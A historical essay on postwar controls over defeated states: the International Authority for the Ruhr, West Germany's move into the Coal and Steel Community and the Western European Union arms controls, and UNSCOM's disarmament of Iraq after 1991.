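The annex to the agreement lists 36 districts, all in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It includes no French or Belgian coalfields, nor the German one around Aachen.

Ophüls accepted the principle of sharing out coal, because he thought a country with mines could not expect free access to its neighbours' markets in normal times and then keep all its coal for itself in a shortage. But he objected that Article 14 bound Germany alone and would have made the Ruhr bear the burden of both shortages and slumps. When coal was scarce, the Ruhr had to supply its customers, but when coal was plentiful, they had no obligation to let it in or to cut their own production along with the Ruhr's.

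Although he had a reason to make the Authority look bad, since he was promoting the treaty that would replace it, the text supports him on this point. The preamble recommends lowering trade barriers between the countries concerned, but no article obliges any of the six to do so.

### The German quarrel over joining

German politicians broadly agreed that the arrangement was one-sided. In a radio address on 1 January 1949, Karl Arnold, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a joint scheme covering Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. According to CVCE, Konrad Adenauer at first supported German recognition of the Authority only if it was extended to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg industrial regions. He did not get this, but by the autumn he was chancellor and wanted to join anyway.

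Adenauer told his cabinet on 25 October why he favoured joining the Authority, according to minutes published by CVCE (1949). He said other countries would see joining as constructive and refusing as obstruction. He also said the Ruhr urgently needed American loans, which would come only if Germany joined. The interior minister replied that the public was not ready, and he feared the effect on the coming state elections in North Rhine-Westphalia.

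The Allies had their own security reasons for wanting a German member. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *17. Sitzung* (1949), Adenauer told parliament on 15 November that he had asked how the Western Allies hoped to solve their security problem. He had learned that they would consider it an important German contribution if his government recognised the Ruhr agreement and replaced its observer on the Authority with a voting member.

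A week later, in the Petersberg Agreement, Adenauer declared his government's "intention of applying" for membership, on the understanding that the six would attach no special conditions. The next day an Allied spokesman went further, saying that Adenauer had definitely committed West Germany to joining (*Control of the Ruhr*, Papers Past).

Parliament debated the agreement in a sitting that ran from 24 November into the next day (Deutscher Bundestag's *18. Sitzung*, 1949). Adenauer argued that if Germany refused to send a representative to the Authority, the Allies would go on dismantling factories to the end. During the debate, Kurt Schumacher called Adenauer the "Chancellor of the Allies", and parliament suspended him for it.

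The opposition also argued that joining would amount to an international agreement, binding Germany to a scheme that stood in the way of a genuinely European one. The government replied that it was not making a treaty, in effect denying that it had consented to the rules. It argued that the Ruhr agreement applied to Germany under occupation law whether or not Germany took its seat, so by joining it was only using a right that the occupiers had granted. Ophüls reports that the Allies never later tried to hold Germany to the agreement as a treaty.

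McCloy (1949), in *United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 1 December that Adenauer had applied for membership that day. John McCloy and the other high commissioners wanted a firmer commitment, a "clear and unequivocal statement" that West Germany assumed its responsibilities. Germany could accede under Article 31 on terms that all six signatories agreed, or the occupying powers alone could decide under Article 9 that it had taken on its obligations. McCloy preferred Article 9 because it kept the decision among the three occupying powers.

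Sources give different dates for the start of West Germany's membership. The database entry in UK Parliament's *Agreement for the Establishment of an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) gives 16 August 1949, but West Germany had no federal government until September. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de instelling van een Internationaal Orgaan voor het Ruhrgebied* (1951), part of the Dutch government's official treaty series, gives 16 December 1949. That fits Adenauer's application on 1 December, so the British entry probably has the right day and the wrong month. The Dutch notice also records the accession under Article 31, which suggests that McCloy did not get the procedure he wanted.

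### The Authority at work

The Authority began work in Düsseldorf in September 1949 under a Belgian executive secretary, Georges Kaeckenbeeck. *Ruhrbehörde im Zwielicht* (Potthoff 1950) gives a good account of its first year. Heinz Potthoff was Germany's deputy member of the Council, nominated by the German trade unions and appointed by the cabinet.

The first big dispute was over the price of Ruhr coal and coke, for which foreign buyers paid on average 5.46 marks a tonne more than German buyers. Strong demand had pushed up export prices, while the German authorities held domestic prices down to keep the cost of living low. Most of the Council wanted to abolish the difference by 1 January 1951. Potthoff estimated that this would cost West Germany about 100 million marks a year, which implies exports of roughly 18 million tonnes.

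The German delegates resisted, supported mainly by the British, and the Council settled for a cut of 1.09 marks from 1 July 1950, which left a difference of 4.37 marks. The Council also decided to allocate coal only to foreign buyers who committed to taking it, which partly met the German complaint that customers had no obligations. The other five members had the nine votes needed to overrule Britain and Germany, but Potthoff credited the Council with preferring a compromise.

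France then complained about rail charges. The German railways charged 4.66 pfennigs per tonne-kilometre to carry Ruhr coal and coke to French and Luxembourg steelworks, but only 2.3 to German seaports and 2.17 to the steelworks at Salzgitter. The railways also carried Lorraine ore to the Ruhr very cheaply, a further advantage for German steelmakers. The German delegates answered that governments everywhere, including the French, used freight rates to help badly located industries, and asked the other members to disclose their own rates. The dispute was unresolved when Potthoff wrote, and he regarded it as a test of whether the Authority meant to hold Germany down or to bring Europe together.

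The third dispute he describes was over information. Marshall Plan countries had submitted detailed economic programmes to the OEEC, and when that requirement ended, some members of the Authority wanted Germany alone to keep supplying the same data for 1950 to 1952. The Germans refused, calling the demand discriminatory. After several near-breakdowns, the Council accepted much less detailed figures. It could have insisted under Article 20, and the Allies could have got the detailed figures from their own coal and steel control groups.

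The amount of coal Germany had to export became the most bitter issue in 1951. Coal was short across Europe, and the Authority made wider use of its power to set export minimums, which left less coal for German users. Ophüls wrote that this had caused much bad blood. But he conceded that the Authority was under pressure from the shortage, that it had used its powers over prices and transport cautiously, and that it had never used its powers over steel production or its powers to protect foreign-owned companies.

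Ophüls and Potthoff were Germans with every reason to complain, so their reports of restraint are somewhat credible. But they were also defending a government decision to join, and the restraint helped to show that membership had been worthwhile. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint was due to German votes, since the British might have opposed abolishing the price difference even if Germany had not joined.

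### Closing the Authority

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to do this on 18 April 1951. The new body could divide the coal of all its members in a shortage, so it would take over the main work of the Ruhr Authority.

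By then no member had much reason to keep the Authority. The Germans were demanding its abolition, and Schuman promised Adenauer that it would go. France was dissatisfied because the Americans and the British dominated it. The British preferred to take important matters to the OEEC, where the unanimity rule meant they could not be outvoted. British officials also doubted that the Germans would keep carrying out the Authority's decisions for much longer. The occupiers still had the legal power to enforce those decisions, so the doubt suggests that nobody expected them to use it.

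In the UK Foreign Office's *Schuman Plan and Allied Controls in Germany* (28 May 1951), the foreign secretary asked the cabinet to let the Authority disappear once the new treaty was working. Britain would lose its three votes on Ruhr coal, but officials thought it gained little from them except a share of German resentment. CVCE also explains the Authority's decline by the easing of shortages, but that does not fit 1951, when a coal shortage made the export quotas so unpopular.

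Later accounts conflict on when the Authority closed, so the date needs to be checked against the treaty texts. CVCE's overview gives 27 May 1952 as the end of the Authority's work and 21 December 1951 as the end of the Ruhr agreement. CVCE's *Agreement relating to the suspension of the activities of the International Authority* (1952) gives the May date as the day of signature but cites a French publication of 20 March 1952, which could not have printed an agreement signed two months later.

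The UK Foreign Office's *Termination of the Functions of the International Authority for the Ruhr* (1952) contains the signed documents. On 19 October 1951 the six governments approved a draft and agreed to sign it as soon as the coal and steel treaty came into force. The treaty did so on 23 July 1952, and all six signed in Paris two days later. The Authority closed in stages, losing its possible powers over disarmament, ownership and investment when the treaty took effect. It stopped dividing exports once the High Authority took over allocation. It was to keep its powers over prices and transport until the common market for coal opened, unless the High Authority released them sooner. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake de instelling van een Internationaal Orgaan voor het Ruhrgebied* (1953) records that the Ruhr agreement ceased to apply when the common market opened on 10 February 1953.

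Some Allied controls over the Ruhr were meant to outlast the Authority. In May 1951 French officials told the British and the Americans that the Military Security Board would still control what German industry did with finished steel. The Allied High Commission would also finish breaking up the coal and steel companies.

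## How controls on West Germany became rules it shared in making, 1950–1986

France promised to close the Ruhr Authority because it preferred the shared coal and steel rules it had proposed. This is an example of conversion, which replaces an imposed control with rules that also bind the former controllers and that the controlled state votes on. Controls on West Germany were converted twice, fully in coal and steel and only partly in armaments. Between the two, the French parliament rejected a European army that a French government had proposed.

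### A High Authority over French and German industry

Jean Monnet, who ran the French planning commission, drafted the plan that Robert Schuman announced in May 1950. Three days later, Acheson (1950) reported in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* that Monnet's group expected pooling coal and steel on an equal basis to lead to real economic integration. An informant also gave his personal view that the plan was meant to end French fear of German aggression, which would leave France no reason to oppose German rearmament.

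The existing controls were also weakening. The Allies limited West German steel production to 11.1 million tons a year but did not count steel for Western defence, and in the winter of 1950–51 West Germany was producing at an annual rate of 12 to 13 million tons. British officials thought the limit more nominal than real and said it remained only because the French insisted on it.

Under the *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community*, signed on 18 April 1951, the six member states delegated most of the daily work to a High Authority of nine people. The governments jointly chose eight of them, and those eight elected the ninth. No more than two could come from the same country, and none could take instructions from a government. Five votes were enough for a decision. Heinz Potthoff, who had been Germany's deputy member on the Ruhr Authority's Council, became one of the first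 nine.

The High Authority's decisions bound companies and governments in every detail. Its recommendations set a binding goal but let them choose how to reach it. The Authority could fix maximum and minimum prices, fine companies, and stop a company from borrowing for an investment the Authority had advised against. It could impose production quotas in a slump, but only with the consent of a Council of the six governments. In a shortage, it could allocate supplies itself if the Council did not agree unanimously on an allocation.

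The Council was an example of pooling. An ordinary majority had to include a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. Either could therefore be outvoted by the other and three smaller members, but together they could block a proposal that all the others supported. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, they both voted against the High Authority's request to impose quotas, which blocked it.

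### The four questions again

In 1949 the rules of the Ruhr Authority already applied to Germany under occupation law, so Adenauer could refuse only a seat and a vote. In 1951 he could refuse the whole European Coal and Steel Community treaty, although the Allied controls would then have stayed in place for the time being.

The new rules covered the coal and steel industries of all six members, whereas the Ruhr rules had covered only German districts. France and Germany had quarrelled over freight rates in the Ruhr Authority. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, experts from all six members had to propose ways of ending discriminatory rates, and the governments had to apply these measures by the time the common market for coal opened. All six governments also had to report their subsidies to the High Authority.

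West Germany had been a minority member of the Ruhr Authority, with no vote on its own default. In the European Coal and Steel Community, France could be found in default under the same rules as West Germany. The High Authority made the charge, the accused government could appeal to a Court of Justice, and penalties needed a two-thirds majority of the Council. West Germany, France and Italy each had 18 seats in the Assembly, which could dismiss the High Authority. The division was not quite equal, because France's 18 included the delegates of the Saar, a German coal region that France had detached after the war and that rejoined Germany in 1957.

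The Germans had no vote on closing the Ruhr Authority. The Community's members bound themselves for fifty years with no right to leave early, and the treaty expired at the end of that term, on 23 July 2002, according to the photo agency picture alliance (2026). France thus made a firmer commitment than any victor of 1919 made to the League of Nations, whose members could leave on two years' notice.

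### How free the German signature was

France had to make West Germany a promise to secure its signature. The UK Foreign Office's *Schuman Treaty* (1951), a secret paper for the British cabinet, records that France "found it necessary" to tell Bonn that it would press for an end to the Allied controls on German heavy industry. An earlier paper, the UK Foreign Office's *Schuman Plan* (1951), predicted that Adenauer would use the promise to win over German opinion, and that France might want the credit at its allies' expense. British ministers had tried to slow France down by asking it not to commit itself in public. France delayed the announcement and reworded its letter to make clear that Britain had promised nothing.

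Adenauer needed the promise because, as he told McCloy in February 1951, he might not find a majority in parliament against the Social Democrats, the industrialists and the trade unions. McCloy was also putting pressure on him. He argued that if the Ruhr's steel companies kept their hold on coal, they could expand whenever coal was short elsewhere, which the French thought contrary to the whole plan. The Allies still had the legal power to break up those companies, so the two sides were hardly negotiating as equals. The American telegrams from these months appear under a US State Department heading that begins "Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification", and the Americans clearly saw themselves as participants.

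The treaty was a contract by Krasner's test, because nobody threatened to make West Germany worse off than it already was. But if West Germany had refused, it would have remained under conditions the Allies had imposed. It would be odd to call its choice entirely free, just as it would be for a prisoner who accepts parole terms because they are better than staying in prison.

These controls were failing anyway, so the comparison with a prisoner goes too far in one respect. The British foreign secretary told the cabinet in May 1951 that they were becoming harder to enforce, and that Britain had kept at least one of them solely to please France. The Americans fully agreed with the French about ending them. The Fondation Jean Monnet's *Autorité internationale de la Ruhr* lists a news agency headline from the months after the signing that raised the possibility of West Germany leaving the Ruhr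 Authority. So a German government that refused to sign could probably have outlasted most of the controls. By signing, Adenauer got rid of them sooner and gained a vote in what replaced them. The German parliament approved the treaty in January 1952.

On the day the ECSC Treaty was signed, the newspaper *Die Welt* described French fears of both the High Authority's power and Germany's economic strength, according to CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty*.

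### Why Britain stayed out

In June 1950 France asked every government to accept the principle of a High Authority with binding powers before talks began, and the British cabinet refused. Britain mined more coal than any of the six, the Labour government had just nationalised the mines and was about to nationalise steel, and ministers did not want an outside body deciding which pits to close. CVCE's *The Ruhr question* contrasts the OEEC's unanimity rule with the majority votes of the Ruhr Authority, and the ministers' preference for unanimity also suggests that they objected to outside control.

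Britain also had much less to gain than West Germany. It had no foreign controls to escape, and the six wanted good relations with it whether it joined or not. The transitional convention obliged them to open talks with the British government as soon as the High Authority was set up. In December 1954 Britain signed an association agreement that provided for consultation and left it free to make its own decisions. Britain lost little by staying out in those years, so this was not a case of go-it-alone power.

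West Germany was the only member of the Community with controls to escape, but France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg accepted the same rules. France wanted reliable access to Ruhr coal, and the smaller countries had spent years watching larger ones decide where that coal went.

### The army that France proposed and then refused

After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States wanted German soldiers for the defence of Western Europe. The French prime minister, René Pleven, answered in October with a plan for a European army that would include German units but no separate German army. In the volume edited by Tanner, Dankward Gerhold explains that this appealed to France because ordinary NATO membership would have given West Germany the same rights as other members, including the right to decide the size of its own forces.

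The six members of the coal and steel scheme signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. The treaty provided for common forces with common uniforms and pay, run by an executive called the Commissariat. Decisions on military questions needed a two-thirds majority in the Community's Council. The day before, West Germany and the three occupying powers had signed an agreement that would restore most of West Germany's sovereignty, but only when all six members had ratified the defence treaty. A French vote against the treaty could therefore delay the end of the occupation.

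Article 107 of the defence treaty banned all members from producing, importing or exporting war material, and even from making prototypes or doing technical research, unless the Commissariat gave permission. A separate agreement drew a line from the Dutch border along the Rhine and the Neckar to Lake Constance, and according to Gerhold, the Commissariat could give permission only west of it. Most of West Germany, including the Ruhr, lay east of the line, so the drafters could single out Germany without naming it.

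The article would have restricted France too. It classed any output of nuclear fuel above 500 grams a year as weapons material, so the French atomic programme would have needed the Commissariat's consent to grow. France would also have lost national control over most of its forces.

In August 1954 the French government asked its partners for changes to the treaty, and they refused at a conference in Brussels. On 30 August the National Assembly passed a procedural motion, by 319 votes to 264, that closed the debate without a vote on the treaty itself. Communists, Gaullists and about half of the Socialists voted for the motion. Gerhold writes that the Assembly took a decision planned for 31 August off its agenda, which is roughly right about the form but obscures the fact that there was a vote. He also writes, incorrectly, that every other member had ratified the treaty. Italy had not.

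French deputies had several motives for rejecting the European Defence Community. The most obvious was sovereignty. France had asked Germany to accept that it would never again have its own army, and the deputies would not accept the same for France. Another was Britain's absence, which would have left France alone in the Community with Germany as the other large military power. The rejection led to the German national army that Pleven had set out to prevent.

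### The bargain of October 1954

Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed a substitute within weeks. West Germany and Italy would join the Brussels Treaty, the 1948 alliance of Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany would also join NATO, and the occupation would end. Nine governments settled the outline in London by 3 October, after John Foster Dulles, by then the American secretary of state, had warned the Europeans what would follow if they kept disagreeing. They signed the agreements in Paris on 23 October.

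The UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955) contains the text of the settlement. The 1948 treaty had listed among its purposes steps to take "in the event of renewal by Germany of a policy of aggression". The new protocol replaced that phrase with a promise to promote the unity of Europe. The alliance took the name Western European Union.

Adenauer declared in London that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, nor certain conventional weapons that he listed. The other members recorded their agreement in Protocol III. The promise was formally voluntary, but much of it came from the annex to Article 107, and the conference would not have ended without it. The German side won some changes. The old list had banned all submarines and military aircraft, while the new one allowed submarines of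 up to 350 tons and all military aircraft except strategic bombers.

The renunciation also covered only manufacture in Germany, so it did not bar West Germany from buying or possessing such weapons or from making them abroad. According to Gerhold, Adenauer made it on the understanding that a fundamental change of circumstances could release Germany from it, and neither Dulles nor the other ministers objected. West Germany gave up that reservation only when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

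The other members took on obligations too. Protocol II capped the land and air forces that all seven could place under NATO command on the European mainland. West Germany's limits were twelve divisions and about 1,350 aircraft. Any increase needed unanimous approval, so West Germany could in principle block a larger French contribution. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the mainland and not to withdraw them against the wishes of the majority, except in an acute overseas emergency. Britain had refused to let a High Authority supervise its coal mines, but it now gave its allies a vote on withdrawing its troops. The French had wanted such a pledge in the defence treaty, and the National Assembly narrowly approved the agreements at the end of December. They took effect in May 1955.

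This second conversion was incomplete. West Germany voted on the rules, many of which bound everyone, but the production bans applied to it alone.

### Whom the arms agency inspected

The Western European Union set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments in Paris in June 1955. The agency checked that West Germany was not making forbidden weapons and that no member held more tanks, heavy guns, warships or other listed arms on the European mainland than its approved level. Each year it sent every government a questionnaire, compared the answers with NATO's figures and national budgets, and then visited some depots and factories. Gerhold gives its staff as 52, while CVCE's *Armaments control* gives about 20 experts, probably because it leaves out the clerks.

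The agency's inspectors worked in threes, normally gave at least five working days' notice, and could be accompanied by national officials. They carried out about 70 inspections a year between 1968 and 1973, fewer than the Allied commission in Germany had made in three days in the 1920s. The agency did not need as many, since it was inspecting an ally that wanted to comply. West Germany did not fill its quota of divisions until the end of 1963, much later than planned.

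The states that had once controlled West Germany caused most of the agency's difficulties. In 1954 Britain had arranged for the agency to work only on the mainland, so it could not inspect factories or depots in Britain. Britain then argued that its depots in Germany were NATO facilities, which NATO had to inspect. After Britain decided in 1957 to cut its forces on the mainland, France wanted the agency to check whether members' forces fell below their promised strength, as well as whether they exceeded it.

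France did much the same with its own weapons. Protocol III said that once a member on the mainland began producing atomic weapons, the Council would set the size of its stock by majority vote. France tested a bomb in 1960 but kept its nuclear weapons outside the agency's control, arguing that deterrence was a purely national matter. A British minister confirmed in Hansard (1968) that the agency did not then control any atomic weapons. A 1957 convention on the legal rights of inspected companies never took effect because France did not ratify it, although West Germany had passed a law to apply it. In 1970, CVCE reports, France "forgot" to declare Mirage fighters built for Israel and held back by an embargo.

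France had even offered to help West Germany get around the ban. In 1957 the two countries' defence ministers signed a secret agreement on joint weapons work, including atomic work, and in November they brought in Italy. The ban applied to production on German territory, so it did not stop German scientists from working on a bomb in France. The Western European Union learned of the arrangement afterwards. Charles de Gaulle ended the atomic part when he returned to power in 1958, before it was clear how far it would go.

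CVCE credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. Its effect is hard to separate from everything else that brought the two countries together in those years, and it can hardly have been the main reason, since France felt free to ignore it. But it did give the Germans an easy way to show every year that they were keeping their word.

### How the limits disappeared

Protocol III let the Council lift the limits on conventional weapons by a two-thirds majority, or five of its seven members, if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended the change on military grounds. France therefore could not block a change by itself. The protocol had no such procedure for lifting the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

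The Germans learned early how to use the rules to their advantage. Protocol II limited the size of their navy, and to exceed those limits they needed a NATO mission that called for more ships. According to a German admiral whom Gerhold cites, they "forgot" a letter describing such a mission on a desk at the supreme commander's headquarters. It came back signed about a month later, in July 1955. By 1957 the navy had two submarines and thirteen supply vessels that the original limits did not allow.

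The production limits were lifted one at a time. West Germany had made its first three requests for changes by the end of 1959, according to a minister in Hansard (1959), and one of the resulting changes allowed it to make guided anti-tank missiles. In May 1961 the Council allowed eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons and dropped the ban on influence mines, which explode when a ship passes near them (Hansard (1961)). By 1973 the Council had amended the warship limits five times, according to Hansard (1980).

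| Weapon | Limit on German production in 1954 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warships | 3,000 tons | Raised in steps from 1958, lifted in July 1980 |
| Submarines | 350 tons | Raised in steps, lifted in July 1980 |
| Influence mines | Banned | Ban lifted in May 1961 |
| Guided and long-range missiles | Banned, except short-range anti-aircraft missiles | Anti-tank missiles allowed by 1959, the rest in June 1984 |
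| Strategic bombers | Banned | Ban lifted in June 1984 |
| Atomic, biological and chemical weapons | Banned | Ban still in force after 1986 |

One change tightened the controls. The 1954 list allowed warships with steam engines, which could have included nuclear-powered ones, since a reactor drives a ship by making steam. In 1968, when West Germany was bringing a nuclear-powered merchant ship into service, the Council amended the list to exclude nuclear-powered warships.

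For a long time few Germans minded the limits. Their industry was busy with civilian work, and the Council usually raised the limits when the navy needed larger ones. That changed after the oil crisis of 1973, when shipyards short of orders wanted to export warships. NATO's commander could recommend changes only for NATO's needs, so the yards lost some large foreign orders to neighbouring countries. Gerhold concludes that the limits had also come to protect the allies' technological lead. He writes from a German perspective, but the complaint is plausible because the states voting on the limits were also Germany's competitors.

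German officials found that an economic argument would not win five votes. They argued instead that West Germany could not help NATO cut the cost of weapons unless it took part on equal terms, and in 1980 the Council dropped the warship limits. Removing the remaining limits was awkward because it would leave the agency's staff with nothing to do, but the Council lifted the last ones on conventional production on 27 June 1984. Only the Soviet government protested. That October the ministers gave the agency new tasks and agreed to end the checks on all members' conventional stocks by 1 January 1986.

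### What made conversion possible

Because of the Cold War, the Western powers needed West German soldiers, and they could not simply order West Germany to provide them. In February 1952 NATO set a goal of 50 active divisions for that year, which it could not reach without German soldiers, and a government that expects its people to fight has to offer them a say. Nobody had needed German soldiers in 1926, when Germany got a vote on the League Council, and the military limits of Versailles still bound Germany while the victors kept their own forces.

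France also had protection against West Germany as it gave up its controls. American troops were in Europe under a treaty, and from 1954 British troops were too. The guarantee that France lost in 1920 might have made French governments more relaxed about German disarmament, but without a Soviet threat the American Senate would probably not have agreed to keep an army in Germany for decades. The division of Germany also made it easier for France to offer equality, because the two countries were now closer in size. West Germany had about 50 million people to France's 42 million, whereas the Germany of the 1920s had over 60 million to France's 40 million.

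Other conditions did not depend on the Cold War. In 1950 France was about to lose its controls on the Ruhr because its allies no longer wanted to enforce them. A controller in that position has a reason to accept rules that also bind itself if they preserve some of its influence. The Cold War explains why the British and Americans lost interest so quickly, but controllers had also grown tired of enforcement in the 1920s, before the Cold War began. France's need for German coal was much older than the Cold War and gave it a motive to share control of coal that it did not have for armies. That difference may explain why French deputies accepted the High Authority and rejected the Commissariat.

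Adenauer's support also mattered, because he could get the arrangements through parliament despite the opposition of his rival Schumacher. But Germany had conciliatory ministers at Locarno too, so a willing government was not enough by itself.

Nobody can say which of these conditions were necessary, because there was only one full conversion and one partial one, both in the same country and decade. Finland is a rough comparison. It kept to its treaty, as it understood it, had a cooperative government and posed no threat, but neither bloc needed its army or coal. By September 1990 its former controllers had still not taken on matching limits. That month Finland announced that the military limits, apart from the ban on atomic weapons, had lost their meaning. It told Britain and the Soviet Union beforehand but did not ask for their consent.

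## Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Security Council later authorised force. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991 but stopped short of Baghdad. Tanner explains that occupying Iraq would have gone beyond the Council's mandate and alarmed Arab governments, and that the White House worried more about Iraq breaking up than about it rearming. As with Germany in 1919, the victors had to disarm a state that kept its own government and much of its army.

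The UN Security Council set the terms on 3 April 1991 in Resolution 687 rather than in a peace treaty. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent, but it made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance. A letter from the Council's president records that Iraq's National Assembly accepted on 6 April and that the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest authority, made the decision legally binding. Iraq's foreign minister complained that the terms were unjust and that his country had no choice. Even if Iraq's acceptance is treated as a kind of agreement, Iraq could not have voided it under the Vienna Convention's rule against treaties obtained by unlawful force, because the Council had authorised the war.

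### What Iraq had to give up

Iraq had to surrender all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, along with the factories and research behind them. It also had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or material usable in them. Iraq had fired missiles during the war but had not used chemical or biological weapons. The preamble to the UN Security Council's *S/RES/687 (1991)* (1991) cites reports that Iraq had tried to obtain materials for a nuclear weapons programme, which would have broken its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

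The Council put no limit on Iraq's troops, tanks, aircraft or short-range missiles. It banned arms imports, but only until it decided otherwise. In the volume edited by Tanner, Johan Molander, a Swedish diplomat who worked on the disarmament effort, interprets this as recognition of Iraq's right to defend itself.

The ban on the listed weapons also covered ordinary equipment that Iraq had used to make them. Under guidelines the inspectors settled in October 1991, Iraq had to destroy all listed weapons and specialised equipment or let the inspectors take them out of the country. It could keep a general-purpose machine only if it asked in writing, named a civilian use and accepted modifications or monitoring. The inspectors would refuse if Iraq wanted the machine for military work, even of a permitted kind.

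### One chairman who answered to the Council

The Council created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and asked the director general of the IAEA, Hans Blix, to deal with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM alone could choose which undeclared sites to inspect, including nuclear ones, so governments sent it their intelligence on all of Iraq's programmes. The Council addressed its requests to Blix rather than to the agency, which kept the agency's governing bodies out of the matter.

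UNSCOM had twenty-one members, but they met only twice in 1991. The Secretary-General had appointed a Swedish diplomat, Rolf Ekéus, as executive chairman. Ekéus could take all decisions alone and answered only to the Security Council. He could take complaints directly to the Council, which had authorised the war, whereas the IMCC had reported through committees. His New York office seldom had more than 30 people, including clerks.

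Ekéus depended heavily on governments, however. UNSCOM at first had no regular budget, and most of its experts, including Ekéus himself, were on loan from their governments. The Council held Iraq liable for the full costs, as the Allies had held Germany, but others had to pay in the meantime. The United States lent a high-altitude U-2 aircraft, which flew with UN markings to photograph targets that UNSCOM chose. UNSCOM could keep these photographs, whereas governments let it view their satellite pictures but not keep them.

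### The first year

The first inspection took place on 14 May 1991. By the end of the year UNSCOM and the IAEA had completed 23 missions at about 120 sites, with teams averaging 20 to 25 people. The teams supervised the destruction of 62 ballistic missiles, four "super-guns" and some 500 major missile parts. They also uncovered three separate programmes to enrich uranium and an advanced design for a nuclear weapon. No government had suspected work on that scale. Iraqis did most of the physical destruction, but UNSCOM directed the dangerous chemical work closely. In early 1992 one team supervised the destruction of 463 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin.

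Iraq hid its nuclear work from the start. In June 1991 it loaded calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets, onto trucks and moved them around the country. Guards kept inspectors out of the barracks where the trucks were parked until the trucks had gone. Headquarters in New York directed the team by secure telephone to a site at Fallujah, where guards fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the trucks. Iraq then admitted the programme. In September an inspection team seized documents on weapon design, and Iraqi troops held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

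The most serious dispute of the first year began in February 1992, when Iraq refused to destroy a long list of equipment for making missiles. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, argued the case in New York, but the Security Council rejected his argument, and American warships moved in the Gulf. On 19 March Iraq gave way and also declared missiles, launchers and chemical warheads that it had been hiding.

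Molander attributes these results to unrestricted access, independent intelligence, and a united Council that could credibly threaten force. His account supports this explanation, since Iraq usually yielded only after the Council or the American navy had reacted. It also shows that the system depended heavily on the Council staying united.

### How the inspections broke down

In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors outside its agriculture ministry for about three weeks. It then admitted a team with no members from the coalition countries, and the team found nothing. In January 1993 the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq after Iraq refused to let UN aircraft land. That November Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, and by mid-1994 UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of the declared chemical weapons, about 690 tonnes of agent and more than 38,000 munitions.

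Iraq had also concealed a biological weapons programme, which came to light in 1995. Molander had written in 1992 that outsiders exaggerated the danger from this programme and that destroying it had posed no problem. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and toxins, and handed over several hundred thousand pages of documents. In 1996 UNSCOM had the main factory demolished, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed plant.

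UNSCOM now concentrated on how Iraq hid things, which led its inspectors to the security services that protected Saddam. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* collects the Council's texts from these years, including a June 1996 resolution that deplored Iraq's refusal to give access. By then the Council was no longer united. In October 1997 France, Russia, China, Egypt and Kenya abstained on a resolution that threatened to bar uncooperative Iraqi officials from travelling. Iraq expelled the American inspectors within weeks, and let them return after Russia intervened.

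In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, obtained access to Saddam's palaces, but Iraq stopped cooperating again that August. Richard Butler, an Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, reported in December that Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors' work. He withdrew his staff on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back afterwards, and people often mistakenly say that it expelled them in 1998. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which Iraq had alleged for years.

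### The sanctions and the dispute over deaths

The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Under Resolution 687 it would lift the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, once it agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Any permanent member could block that decision. The United States said several times that it would keep the sanctions while Saddam remained in power, and in 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq complied on weapons. Iraq therefore had little reason to expect that full cooperation would end the embargo.

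The embargo impoverished Iraq. In 1991 the Council offered to let it sell a limited amount of oil under UN supervision to buy food and medicine, but Iraq refused because it considered the conditions an attack on its sovereignty. Molander blamed the regime for starving its own people. Iraq did not accept a similar scheme until 1996. According to a later UN inquiry, it took about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies that traded under the scheme.

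The best-known figure for the human cost of the sanctions, half a million dead children, is probably wrong. Researchers on a UN food mission estimated 567,000 child deaths in 1995, but one of them revisited the families and withdrew the finding in 1997. In 1999 UNICEF reported, based on a large survey, that deaths of children under five in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled, from 56 to 131 per thousand births. It calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in mortality had continued.

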